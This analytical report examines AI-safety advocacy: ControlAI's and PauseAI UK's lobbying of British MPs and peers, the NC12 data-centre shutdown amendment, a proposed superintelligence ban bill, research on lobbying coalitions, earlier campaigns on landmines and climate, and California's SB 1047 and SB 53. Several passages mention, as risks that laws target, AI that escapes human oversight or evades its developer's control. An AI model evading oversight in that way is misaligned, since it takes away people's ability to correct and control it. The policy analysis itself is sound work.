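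But lobbying on a new subject also has advantages. Few MPs had already taken a position on superintelligence, and no party treated opposition to regulating it as a test of loyalty. ControlAI also asked for less than the People's Pledge, whose supporters were challenging their leaders over one of the most divisive questions in British politics.

Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff, wrote the assessment. ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft. The assessment discloses all of this and gives enough detail for a reader to redo the calculations. Its figures support the claim that ControlAI is an efficient recruiter, but the claim that it is exceptional depends on giving a peer or a member of the Welsh parliament the same weight as an MP.

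### Two debates in the Lords

Two peers who had signed the statement soon raised the issue in Parliament. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He cited a recent warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI that might escape human oversight, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that he began by thanking ControlAI for its support.

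Lord Hunt's thanks are better evidence that ControlAI helped him than its own claim, because he had no need to mention the help. But they don't establish that he would have stayed silent without it. Lord Fairfax's use of the MI5 warning also suggests that peers were hearing about the danger from more than one source.

One speaker in Lord Hunt's debate cited the 14-day rule on embryo research as a reason for Britain to act early. In the 1980s, a committee under Baroness Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long. Other countries later adopted the rule. The comparison is encouraging for those who want limits before superintelligence exists, but embryo researchers did not face the commercial pressure on AI developers, who are competing for trillions of dollars.

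Both debates were short and ended without a vote. They put the subject on the parliamentary record and required a minister to reply, which is still the attention step of the policy ladder. On 3 February, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead ControlAI's campaign, asked when the government expected superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

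### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with drafting input from ControlAI. The amendment would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) sets three conditions for an emergency. An important computer network must have been compromised, an AI system must have caused or contributed to the problem, and the problem must pose a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install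 shutdown equipment and practise shutdowns, and failing to do so would be an offence.

These powers would deal with a disaster that had already begun, so a minister couldn't use them to stop a company from building superintelligence merely because it was dangerous. They would also cover only data centres in Britain, while American companies train most frontier AI elsewhere. For someone worried about extinction, the more relevant part may be a requirement that the government report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including AI that can escape human oversight.

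The amendment refers to systems with certain dangerous abilities, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". It gives superintelligence as an example within a wider category without defining it separately, so ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates when it calls the wording potentially the first definition of superintelligence in law.

Eleven other MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of them appear on ControlAI's list of signatories, as does Sobel. Roughly one in five of the MPs who had signed went on to back a specific legal text, which is the clearest sign that the signatures lead to further action. The rest did not, although some ministers and their aides can't sponsor amendments against their own government.

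NC12 doesn't appear to have been added to the bill. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June. MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether NC12 was one of them. In one vote, MPs rejected a proposed strategy on foreign technology by 255 to 77, which gives an idea of the government's majority against amendments it opposed. The bill was not yet in force at the start of December.

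### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill with parliamentary lawyers, shown an earlier draft to the prime minister's office and advertised on its website for an MP willing to introduce it.

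ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also let the authorities monitor and restrict technologies that might lead to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

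The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can evade, displace or disable the human authorities responsible. Defining it by the threat it poses avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but the definition would be difficult to enforce. Regulators would have to judge whether a system could overpower the authorities before it had tried to, and by the time they were certain, it could be too late. In practice, they would probably rely mostly on the powers over earlier technologies, so whether companies could operate under the law would depend on which technologies officials decided to include.

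Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and argued that Britain couldn't be sovereign if it allowed one. Baroness Berger has made a similar appeal to sovereignty. Such appeals are a sensible way to reach MPs who dislike depending on American technology, but they can also attract people whose aims differ from ControlAI's. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence, so ControlAI might gain an ally who would also help to build more powerful AI.

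Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The MPs and peers also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement.

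The letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement. By May, 93 Westminster politicians had signed the statement, so support fell by about a quarter when ControlAI's demand became explicit. However, the two lists differ in more than length. Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell signed both, while the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter but was not on the May list. Some politicians may also have missed the letter or had too little time to decide.

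The government refused to support the bill on the day it appeared. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Without government support, a backbencher's bill seldom gets enough debating time to become law. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. What happened that day is unconfirmed, but Britain still had no ban at the end of November.

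Sobel and ControlAI may not have expected the bill to pass. MPs often propose bills like this to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. The bill forced the government to state a position and gave supporters something specific to sign. It belongs with NC12 on the third step of the policy ladder.

### What ministers have decided

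The government expressed growing concern about AI in the year to November 2026 but did not propose a law on frontier AI. In December 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. In July 2026, a peer asked in the Lords about AI legislation, and the minister who replied cited a "regulation for growth" bill, intended to help the country benefit from AI. Labour had still not fulfilled its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

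On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and might soon advance faster than people could control it. He said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency and that he wanted members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

This is close to one request in the September letter, which Sobel had also made in July, writing for PoliticsHome that AI safety "must form part of our presidency". ControlAI and its supporters could reasonably hope that they helped, but Burnham had other reasons. He cited evidence from the AI Security Institute that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement, and he disclosed that hackers had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's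 office before May, probably under Burnham's predecessor.

The compact's content doesn't settle the matter either. Burnham did not adopt the ban. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists the compact's four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI does good. A strict rule that humans must always be able to step in could prevent companies from releasing a system that nobody knew how to control, but companies could satisfy a weak one with a promise.

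Companies had far more opportunity than ControlAI to speak to ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for technology held 314 of the industry meetings, nearly five a week. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined.

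The comparison exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage in one way, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. Its 160 meetings with politicians and officials don't appear in the ministerial records, and neither do companies' meetings with backbenchers, which nobody has to disclose. The 530 meetings could also be about anything to do with AI, so many probably dealt with investment or public services rather than safety rules. Ministers would need to talk to AI companies whatever they thought of superintelligence.

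Even so, the strategy appears to have a weakness. British governments control most of the Commons timetable and usually have a majority, so a hundred sympathetic backbenchers can't pass a law that ministers oppose. They can make it more embarrassing for ministers to refuse, and some may later become ministers themselves. ControlAI has quickly built this kind of support but has not persuaded the government to accept either of the legal texts it helped to write.

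### Briefings in other countries

ControlAI has tried the same method in Canada, the United States and Germany. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, roughly three times the monthly rate of each of the British staff. Several parliamentary hearings followed. At one, whose transcript appears on Government of Canada Publications, Connor Leahy of Conjecture, the company from which ControlAI emerged, urged Canada to prevent superintelligence on its soil. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 staff met only 18 members of Congress in about nine months, though they also briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The method can clearly win meetings outside Britain, but American lawmakers seem harder to reach in person. ControlAI has said it is working with foreign legislators on similar bans. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in September, as reported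 in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but this doesn't establish that ControlAI's briefings persuaded him.

### PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK used politicians' names to pressure a company instead of the government. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories accused the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The main complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without first letting the AI Security Institute test it.

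PauseAI UK has variously said that 60, "over 60" and 63 politicians signed. The best figure to use is 63, since the others look like rounded versions of it.

A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK lists this among its results. The letter may plausibly have contributed, since the change came after it and matched its aims, and Google had just received bad publicity in TIME magazine and had reason to avoid more.

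The rest of the case is weaker. PauseAI UK cites nobody at Google or the institute who says the letter made a difference. Google may have acted for its own reasons, such as wanting a less rushed launch. PauseAI had also protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer, so even if public pressure influenced Google, the letter may not have been the only cause.

Comparing Google with its competitors could help show whether the letter mattered. If other companies gave the institute early access to their models in the same months without anyone writing to them, Google may simply have been following normal practice. The letter would look more important if only Google became more open. Emails between Google and the institute would be better evidence. The letter may have helped to win the access, but there isn't yet enough evidence for PauseAI UK to claim credit for it.

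Even if the letter worked, the gain was limited. Google gave access voluntarily, so it could refuse again with the next model. Early access also doesn't oblige a company to delay a release if the testers find something dangerous.

The letter more clearly helped PauseAI UK find allies. Several MPs who signed it later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety, which PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The group sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Its director, Joseph Miller, believes that the MPs Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used its notes. Mohamed then tabled one of PauseAI UK's proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asked for its help with questions to ministers.

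These are small numbers. PauseAI UK held a documentary screening in Parliament that October, which two MPs, one peer and four or five staff attended. But one committed MP can table an amendment, so a group with very little money may achieve more by maintaining relationships with a few reliable allies than by attracting a large audience.

Some of these politicians were also working with ControlAI. Lake and Mohamed both co-sponsored NC12, and Lake had signed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI had been briefing politicians for about eight months when PauseAI UK published its letter, and those briefings may have made some of them more willing to sign. Mohamed's earlier work with PauseAI UK may likewise have made him more willing to support NC12. With so few MPs active on the issue, both groups can truthfully count the same MP as a success.

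## Single organisations and coalitions in other causes

ControlAI and PauseAI UK might have got further in Parliament with more allies, but it is too early to tell from campaigns on AI. Political scientists have studied lobbying coalitions on other subjects for decades, and several older movements also asked governments to limit a technology.

### What allies add and what they cost

Allies most obviously bring resources. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, divided the advocates on each American policy issue into "sides" that wanted the same outcome. Fewer than 60% of interest groups had a lobbyist of their own, but over 80% of sides included a group that did. Allies can also share information, such as which legislator is wavering. If a campaign annoys a minister, no single group takes all the blame. And when unlikely partners, such as a business association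 and a charity, ask for the same law, a politician can expect fewer complaints after she votes for it.

The first drawback of a coalition is that its members have to agree on what to ask for. Suppose PauseAI, a nurses' union and a parents' group draft a joint letter. PauseAI wants to halt the training of frontier AI, the union wants a say over AI in hospitals, and the parents want age limits on chatbots. Each has to consult its own members, which takes weeks, and they may end up asking for something vague like "responsible AI", which a lawmaker could support without reducing the risk of extinction.

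The economist Mancur Olson explained another drawback in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If people will benefit from a result whether or not they helped to achieve it, each of them has a reason to leave the work to others. A treaty that prevented extinction would be an extreme case, because it would protect everyone, including its opponents. Olson expected this free riding to be worst in large groups, where one member's contribution makes little difference and few notice if it is missing. In a coalition of 100 organisations, many may lend their logo and do nothing else.

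Groups that stay out of coalitions can free ride too. Friedman and Heinle (2019) built a mathematical model of lobbying over rules that apply to everyone alike, with banking regulation in mind. In their model, free riding gives lobbyists a reason to form coalitions, because members can agree to share the cost. Heaney and Leifeld (2018), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may also contribute more when a coalition includes both political parties, if they take that as a sign it will win.

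The political scientist Paul Sabatier used "coalition" more broadly. In the advocacy coalition framework, which he developed from the late 1980s, a coalition is made up of people, including officials, researchers and journalists, who share basic beliefs about an issue and coordinate over many years. They will compromise on details but rarely change their basic beliefs, so major policy changes often follow an outside shock, such as an economic crisis or a new government. If Sabatier was right, people who fear extinction from AI could work together for a decade, while their partnership with a union worried about jobs might end as soon as either side got what it wanted.

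### Money, numbers and the status quo

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to avoid studying only famous lobbying battles. They selected organisations from official lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

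In six out of ten issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Most of the issues involved at least six years of lobbying. ControlAI has been lobbying for about two years, so its failure to win a law so far is normal and doesn't show that its method is wrong.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The two sides usually had similar amounts of money, so this doesn't show that money is useless. Advocates of change had a large advantage in resources on 12 issues and won some change on five of them. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage on seven issues and kept the policy on six.

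Having more advocates on a side made no clear difference either. The relationship between numbers and success was weak enough to be due to chance. But large sides tend to form when the opposition is powerful, so a big alliance could be useful and still lose often. A "side" also includes groups that never spoke to each other, so this finding is better evidence about numbers than about formal coalitions.

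The president's administration mattered much more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of a policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. The result is for the United States, but it fits ControlAI's difficulty with ministers in Britain.

Conflicts with business offer some encouragement for coalitions. Business won nine of its 11 conflicts with labour unions. In 16 other issues, it faced citizens' groups partnered with unions or professional associations, and it won nine while the coalitions won seven. With so few issues, the coalitions' better record could easily be luck.

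The most relevant warning for AI groups may be that advocates of change worked against each other in 22 of the 98 issues, while defenders of the status quo nearly always formed a single side. Groups that want to ban superintelligence and groups that want companies to publish safety plans could easily make the same mistake. The data are more than 20 years old, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether business has gained ground since.

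### When size helps and when diversity helps

In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee examined when coalitions influence federal rulemaking, in which American agencies turn laws into detailed regulations after inviting public comments. Earlier research had found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, or even did worse. Nelson and Yackee used agency documents and a survey of interest groups, and found that coalitions could influence a rule when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information.

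This suggests a new member is most useful when it knows something the others don't. If an agency is deciding how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, one biosecurity laboratory could help a coalition more than 50 extra signatures would.

A coalition can be large without being diverse, for example if it consists of 100 environmental charities. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She compared how often they got the policies they wanted and examined whether this depended on "advocacy salience", the amount of attention an issue got from lobbyists rather than voters.

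Coalitions with more varied members were significantly more successful on issues that many lobbyists were working on, but less successful on issues that few were working on. Junk argues that politicians want evidence of broad support when a decision is likely to be controversial, and that conflict also gives dissimilar partners a reason to tolerate their differences. When an issue attracts little lobbying, the partners still have trouble cooperating but gain little from showing broad support.

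Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, came to a partly different conclusion from Junk's. She analysed comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with different types of organisation, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated ones. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, as did those working on less prominent rules, where Junk would have expected diversity to be a disadvantage.

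The two researchers may disagree because they studied different decisions. Officials writing an obscure regulation mostly need information, which varied organisations can provide, while politicians in a public dispute also need protection from criticism. But neither researcher could assign coalitions to issues at random, so other differences between the countries or the groups might explain the disagreement.

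For AI, having a variety of groups in a coalition probably helps more now than it did a few years ago. AI companies lobby heavily and many other interests have joined in, so a bill on frontier AI draws more attention than it used to. A narrower coalition of experts might still do well when an agency is settling the details of a rule.

In American national policymaking, a few large organisations often mobilise many smaller ones that can't afford to lobby on their own, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a dissertation on public pressure and federal rules. The choice between a single organisation and a coalition may therefore be partly about timing, since one organisation can start a campaign and then recruit others.

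### Four earlier campaigns

| Campaign | Started by | Joined by | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, Britain | Friends of the Earth, 2005 | More than 100 groups in a parallel coalition | The Climate Change Act | 3½ years |
| International Campaign to Ban Landmines | Six organisations, 1992 | More than 1,000 organisations | A treaty that 122 governments signed in 1997 | About 5 years |
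| Nuclear freeze, United States | The researcher Randall Forsberg, 1980 | Peace groups, churches and local governments | A non-binding resolution in one house of Congress, but no freeze | 3 years |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe | Greenpeace and other environmental groups, about 1996 | Farmers, consumer groups and eventually supermarkets | No new approvals from late 1998 to 2004 | 2–3 years |

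### The Big Ask

The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a law that would make the British government cut emissions every year, is the best case for a single organisation. Two staff members, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, came up with the idea in late 2004, when Britain was failing to meet its own carbon dioxide targets. In February 2005, Friends of the Earth asked other environmental groups for support. WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait, and Greenpeace rejected the idea. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to do so.

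*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* (Carter and Childs, 2018) concludes that the organisation played a critical role in getting the Climate Change Act passed. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth and helped run the campaign, so he was not neutral. However, he and Carter also interviewed politicians and officials, and they acknowledge that the campaign was one of several causes.

The campaign did much of its early recruiting before a large coalition existed. It launched on 25 May 2005, and by mid-July more than 200 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion supporting a climate law. A few allies, including WWF and Christian Aid, were helping by then. But Stop Climate Chaos, the coalition of more than 100 environmental, religious, development and women's groups and trade unions, didn't launch until September.

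Campaigners found that about 200 postcards from constituents were usually enough to get an MP to sign, far fewer than the number of emails behind each ControlAI signature. This may be partly because Friends of the Earth's local groups concentrated on one constituency at a time, so each MP got a large batch from people who could vote against them. Signing a motion about climate change was also easier than signing a statement about superintelligence.

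The decisive moment came on 1 September 2006, when David Cameron, the Conservative leader, joined the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. Cameron was using the environment to improve his party's image. David Miliband, Labour's environment secretary, had been sceptical but privately admitted, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Six weeks later, he announced that the government would legislate. The government included a climate bill in its programme that November, 18 months after the campaign began. By then, 412 MPs had signed the motion.

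The evidence is strong that Friends of the Earth was decisive in getting the bill tabled. The group had written a draft, and Miliband thanked it publicly on the day the government announced its programme. He also hired Worthington to help write the government's bill. Winning the vote depended more on competition between the parties, which no campaign group could have created by itself.

The wider coalition may have mattered more as the bill went through Parliament. In an interview published by the Energy Institute, an advocate of the Act ranks broad civil society mobilisation first among the reasons it passed so easily. Stories of Change, a British research project on energy, describes a coalition led by Friends of the Earth that included the National Trust and the Women's Institutes. Friends of the Earth worked with other groups and MPs to raise the 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions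 to 80% and to include aviation and shipping, but it failed to get the annual targets it wanted. MPs passed the bill by 463 votes to three in October 2008, after more than 200,000 people had contacted their MPs, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008).

Carter and Childs describe a turf war between the allies, in which Friends of the Earth tried to protect its idea while Stop Climate Chaos was divided over whether to support the campaign. Friends of the Earth had to bargain even when it worked alone. To get its own staff to agree, the organisers had to promise work on aviation and transport, most of which they never did, and colleagues on other campaigns resented losing resources.

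Campaigners have also enforced the Climate Change Act in court. Friends of the Earth's *How the Climate Change Act helped us hold the government to account* describes how the organisation won a case over the government's net zero strategy with only two specialised allies, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project.

Friends of the Earth then helped sister groups try the same campaign elsewhere in Europe. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups and parliament's environment committee supported a climate bill, but the fossil fuel industry opposed it and the government withdrew it shortly before the 2010 election. The Hungarian coalition had about four times as many groups as the British one, but its campaigners had less money. It is also harder to pressure individual politicians in countries where people vote for party lists.

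A small AI group can't simply copy the British success. lgonza and their co-author estimate that Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff during the Big Ask, roughly ten times as many as ControlAI. With about 200 local groups as well, this single organisation had the reach of a modest coalition.

### The campaign against landmines

A coalition of six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They were already clearing mines or working with people injured by them, so they could supply both evidence and witnesses.

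Allies did little to weaken the demand for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. Organisations joined by supporting the ban, so they didn't have to negotiate it afterwards. Each could campaign in its own country in its own way. When the United States asked for exceptions during the final negotiations in 1997, including one for mines in Korea, the other governments refused and the United States didn't sign the treaty.

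Canada's government may have been decisive in securing a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, though no single campaign group was. Talks under an existing weapons convention required consensus, so any country could block a ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a new treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines helped persuade them to come, and 122 signed in December 1997. The campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

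In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price gives the campaigners much of the credit for making landmines an international issue. They compared mines with weapons that governments already considered unacceptable, such as poison gas, and made governments explain why they still needed mines. Because the coalition had members in dozens of countries, it could ask many governments at once.

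The landmine ban treaty came into force in 1999, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Campaigners could accept this, because each country that gave up mines made some people safer. A ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would not cover most frontier AI companies, and a system built in either country could endanger everyone else. Treaties can also lose members. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia began to withdraw from the landmine ban.

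### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement made the demand closest to PauseAI's. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought existing peace groups were wasting their strength on separate campaigns, so she wrote a short text they could all support.

Forsberg was probably decisive in the first step of the policy ladder, because she gave a scattered movement a demand that people could understand in one sentence. The coalition then won far more public support than AI campaigners have. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York, partly in support of a nuclear freeze. Voters approved the freeze in most of the states where it was on the ballot that year.

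The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983. Later that month, it voted to fund development of a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze, President Reagan opposed it throughout, and voters re-elected him easily in 1984.

David Meyer's history of the nuclear freeze movement, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how politicians took up the freeze but weakened it. The simple demand attracted a very broad coalition, but it also let members of Congress support the slogan without agreeing to halt any particular weapon. Something similar could happen with a pause on AI if politicians can endorse it without naming the systems that companies would have to stop building.

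The movement may have had indirect effects. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits antinuclear campaigners with pushing Reagan towards arms control, and in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev. Even on Wittner's account, the treaty was not what the movement, the largest of the four coalitions, had asked for, and it depended on leaders the movement could not control.

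### Genetically modified crops

Many separate groups campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, without a single leader or plan. Greenpeace protested when American GM soya began reaching European ports in late 1996. Friends of the Earth, organic farmers and consumer groups ran their own campaigns, and some activists pulled up crops. Europeans had recently learned that "mad cow disease" could infect people, and many no longer believed officials who said food was safe.

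The campaigners' greatest early successes were with companies. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and larger chains soon followed. In June 1999, five EU governments said they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules, and the EU approved no new GM crops until 2004.

Greenpeace was probably important in getting attention, but so many groups were involved that it is hard to show any one was decisive. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman points to the industry's own vulnerability. Biotechnology companies needed supermarkets to sell food made from their crops. Supermarkets were competing for shoppers' trust and could buy other ingredients at little extra cost, so a fairly small number of complaints could frighten them.

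These campaigners also had the advantage of defending the status quo. A company couldn't sell a new GM crop in Europe without approval, so its opponents only had to persuade enough governments to keep refusing it. In most countries, AI companies need no permission to train a more powerful model, so their opponents have to win a new law, which Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest is much harder.

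### How far the comparisons hold

Famous campaigns are a biased sample, as they are in research on protests. Baumgartner and colleagues think research on lobbying also relies too much on "captivating examples". lgonza and their co-author acknowledge that they compared ControlAI with relatively successful campaigns. Three of the four campaigns discussed here won a law, a treaty or a halt to approvals, while policy stayed the same on most of the randomly chosen American issues.

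Visible victims also helped some of these movements. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that international campaigns do best when they can show bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of events that makes someone responsible. Landmines fit this description almost perfectly, and nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima. For most of the debate about AI existential risk, campaigners had no disaster to show and asked politicians to act on an argument about the future.

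The attack on Hugging Face gave AI campaigners an incident that a named company was responsible for. But a breach of computer systems is much less moving than a photograph of an injured child. The campaign against GM crops suggests that victims are not essential, because it succeeded without good evidence that the crops had made anyone ill. It relied on distrust left over from a different food scandal. AI campaigners might benefit from similar distrust of technology companies, though this could lead to rules on privacy or children's safety rather than on superintelligence.

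The strength of the industry may be the most serious difference. Landmines cost as little as $3 each and earned their makers little money, so few companies had much reason to fight a ban. Even the energy industry was divided over climate policy. In July 2005, some energy companies joined environmental groups in asking the prime minister for annual targets, because they wanted certainty before investing in cleaner technology.

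Some AI companies might likewise welcome safety rules that also bind their competitors. A ban on building superintelligence would be harder for them to accept. Friends of the Earth chose not to say how Britain should meet its targets, and didn't even reject nuclear power, so most energy companies could imagine a profitable future under the law it campaigned for. A company whose investors expect it to build superintelligence has much less room to adapt to a ban.

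## Passing a law by coalition: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's experience is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a coalition can pass a law on frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Each had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to draft it. Two of the three were the same for both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. But SB 53 required much less of AI companies, so its success doesn't prove that the coalition had become more effective.

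The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the terms of both bills just before the final votes on SB 53. The voting results for SB 1047 come from Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the AI safety movement, and those for SB 53 come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
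| Main duties | Safety protocol before training, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Published safety framework, risk summary for each new model, reports of serious incidents |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
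| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Votes | Assembly 49–15, Senate 29–9 | Assembly 45–7 (preliminary count), Senate 37–0 on an earlier version |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed, in force since 1 January 2026 |

For someone worried about extinction, the most important difference is that SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing some models. Under SB 53, a company can release any model, provided that it publishes and follows a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One of the causes it lists is a model that evades its developer's control.

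SB 53 also has much smaller penalties, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first offence. But SB 1047 reserved those penalties for models that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while a company can break SB 53 by failing to publish a document.

### The first coalition and the veto

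SB 1047 came about partly by luck. According to Astral Codex Ten, an acquaintance of the blog's author explained AI risk to Wiener because somebody happened to ask her to. Wiener had also been attending "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it gives only their side.

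A very broad coalition supported SB 1047. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed its members in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The coalition included more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, four other labour organisations, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. In September alone, over 4,000 people called the governor's office to ask him to sign the bill. Elon Musk praised it, and Anthropic considered it good on balance after Wiener adopted some of the company's suggestions.

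OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move on a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, was also an opponent.

Both sides claimed public support but disagreed over how poll questions should be worded. The sponsors said that 77% of Californian voters were in favour. When supporters and opponents agreed on a neutral question, 62% were in favour and 25% against.

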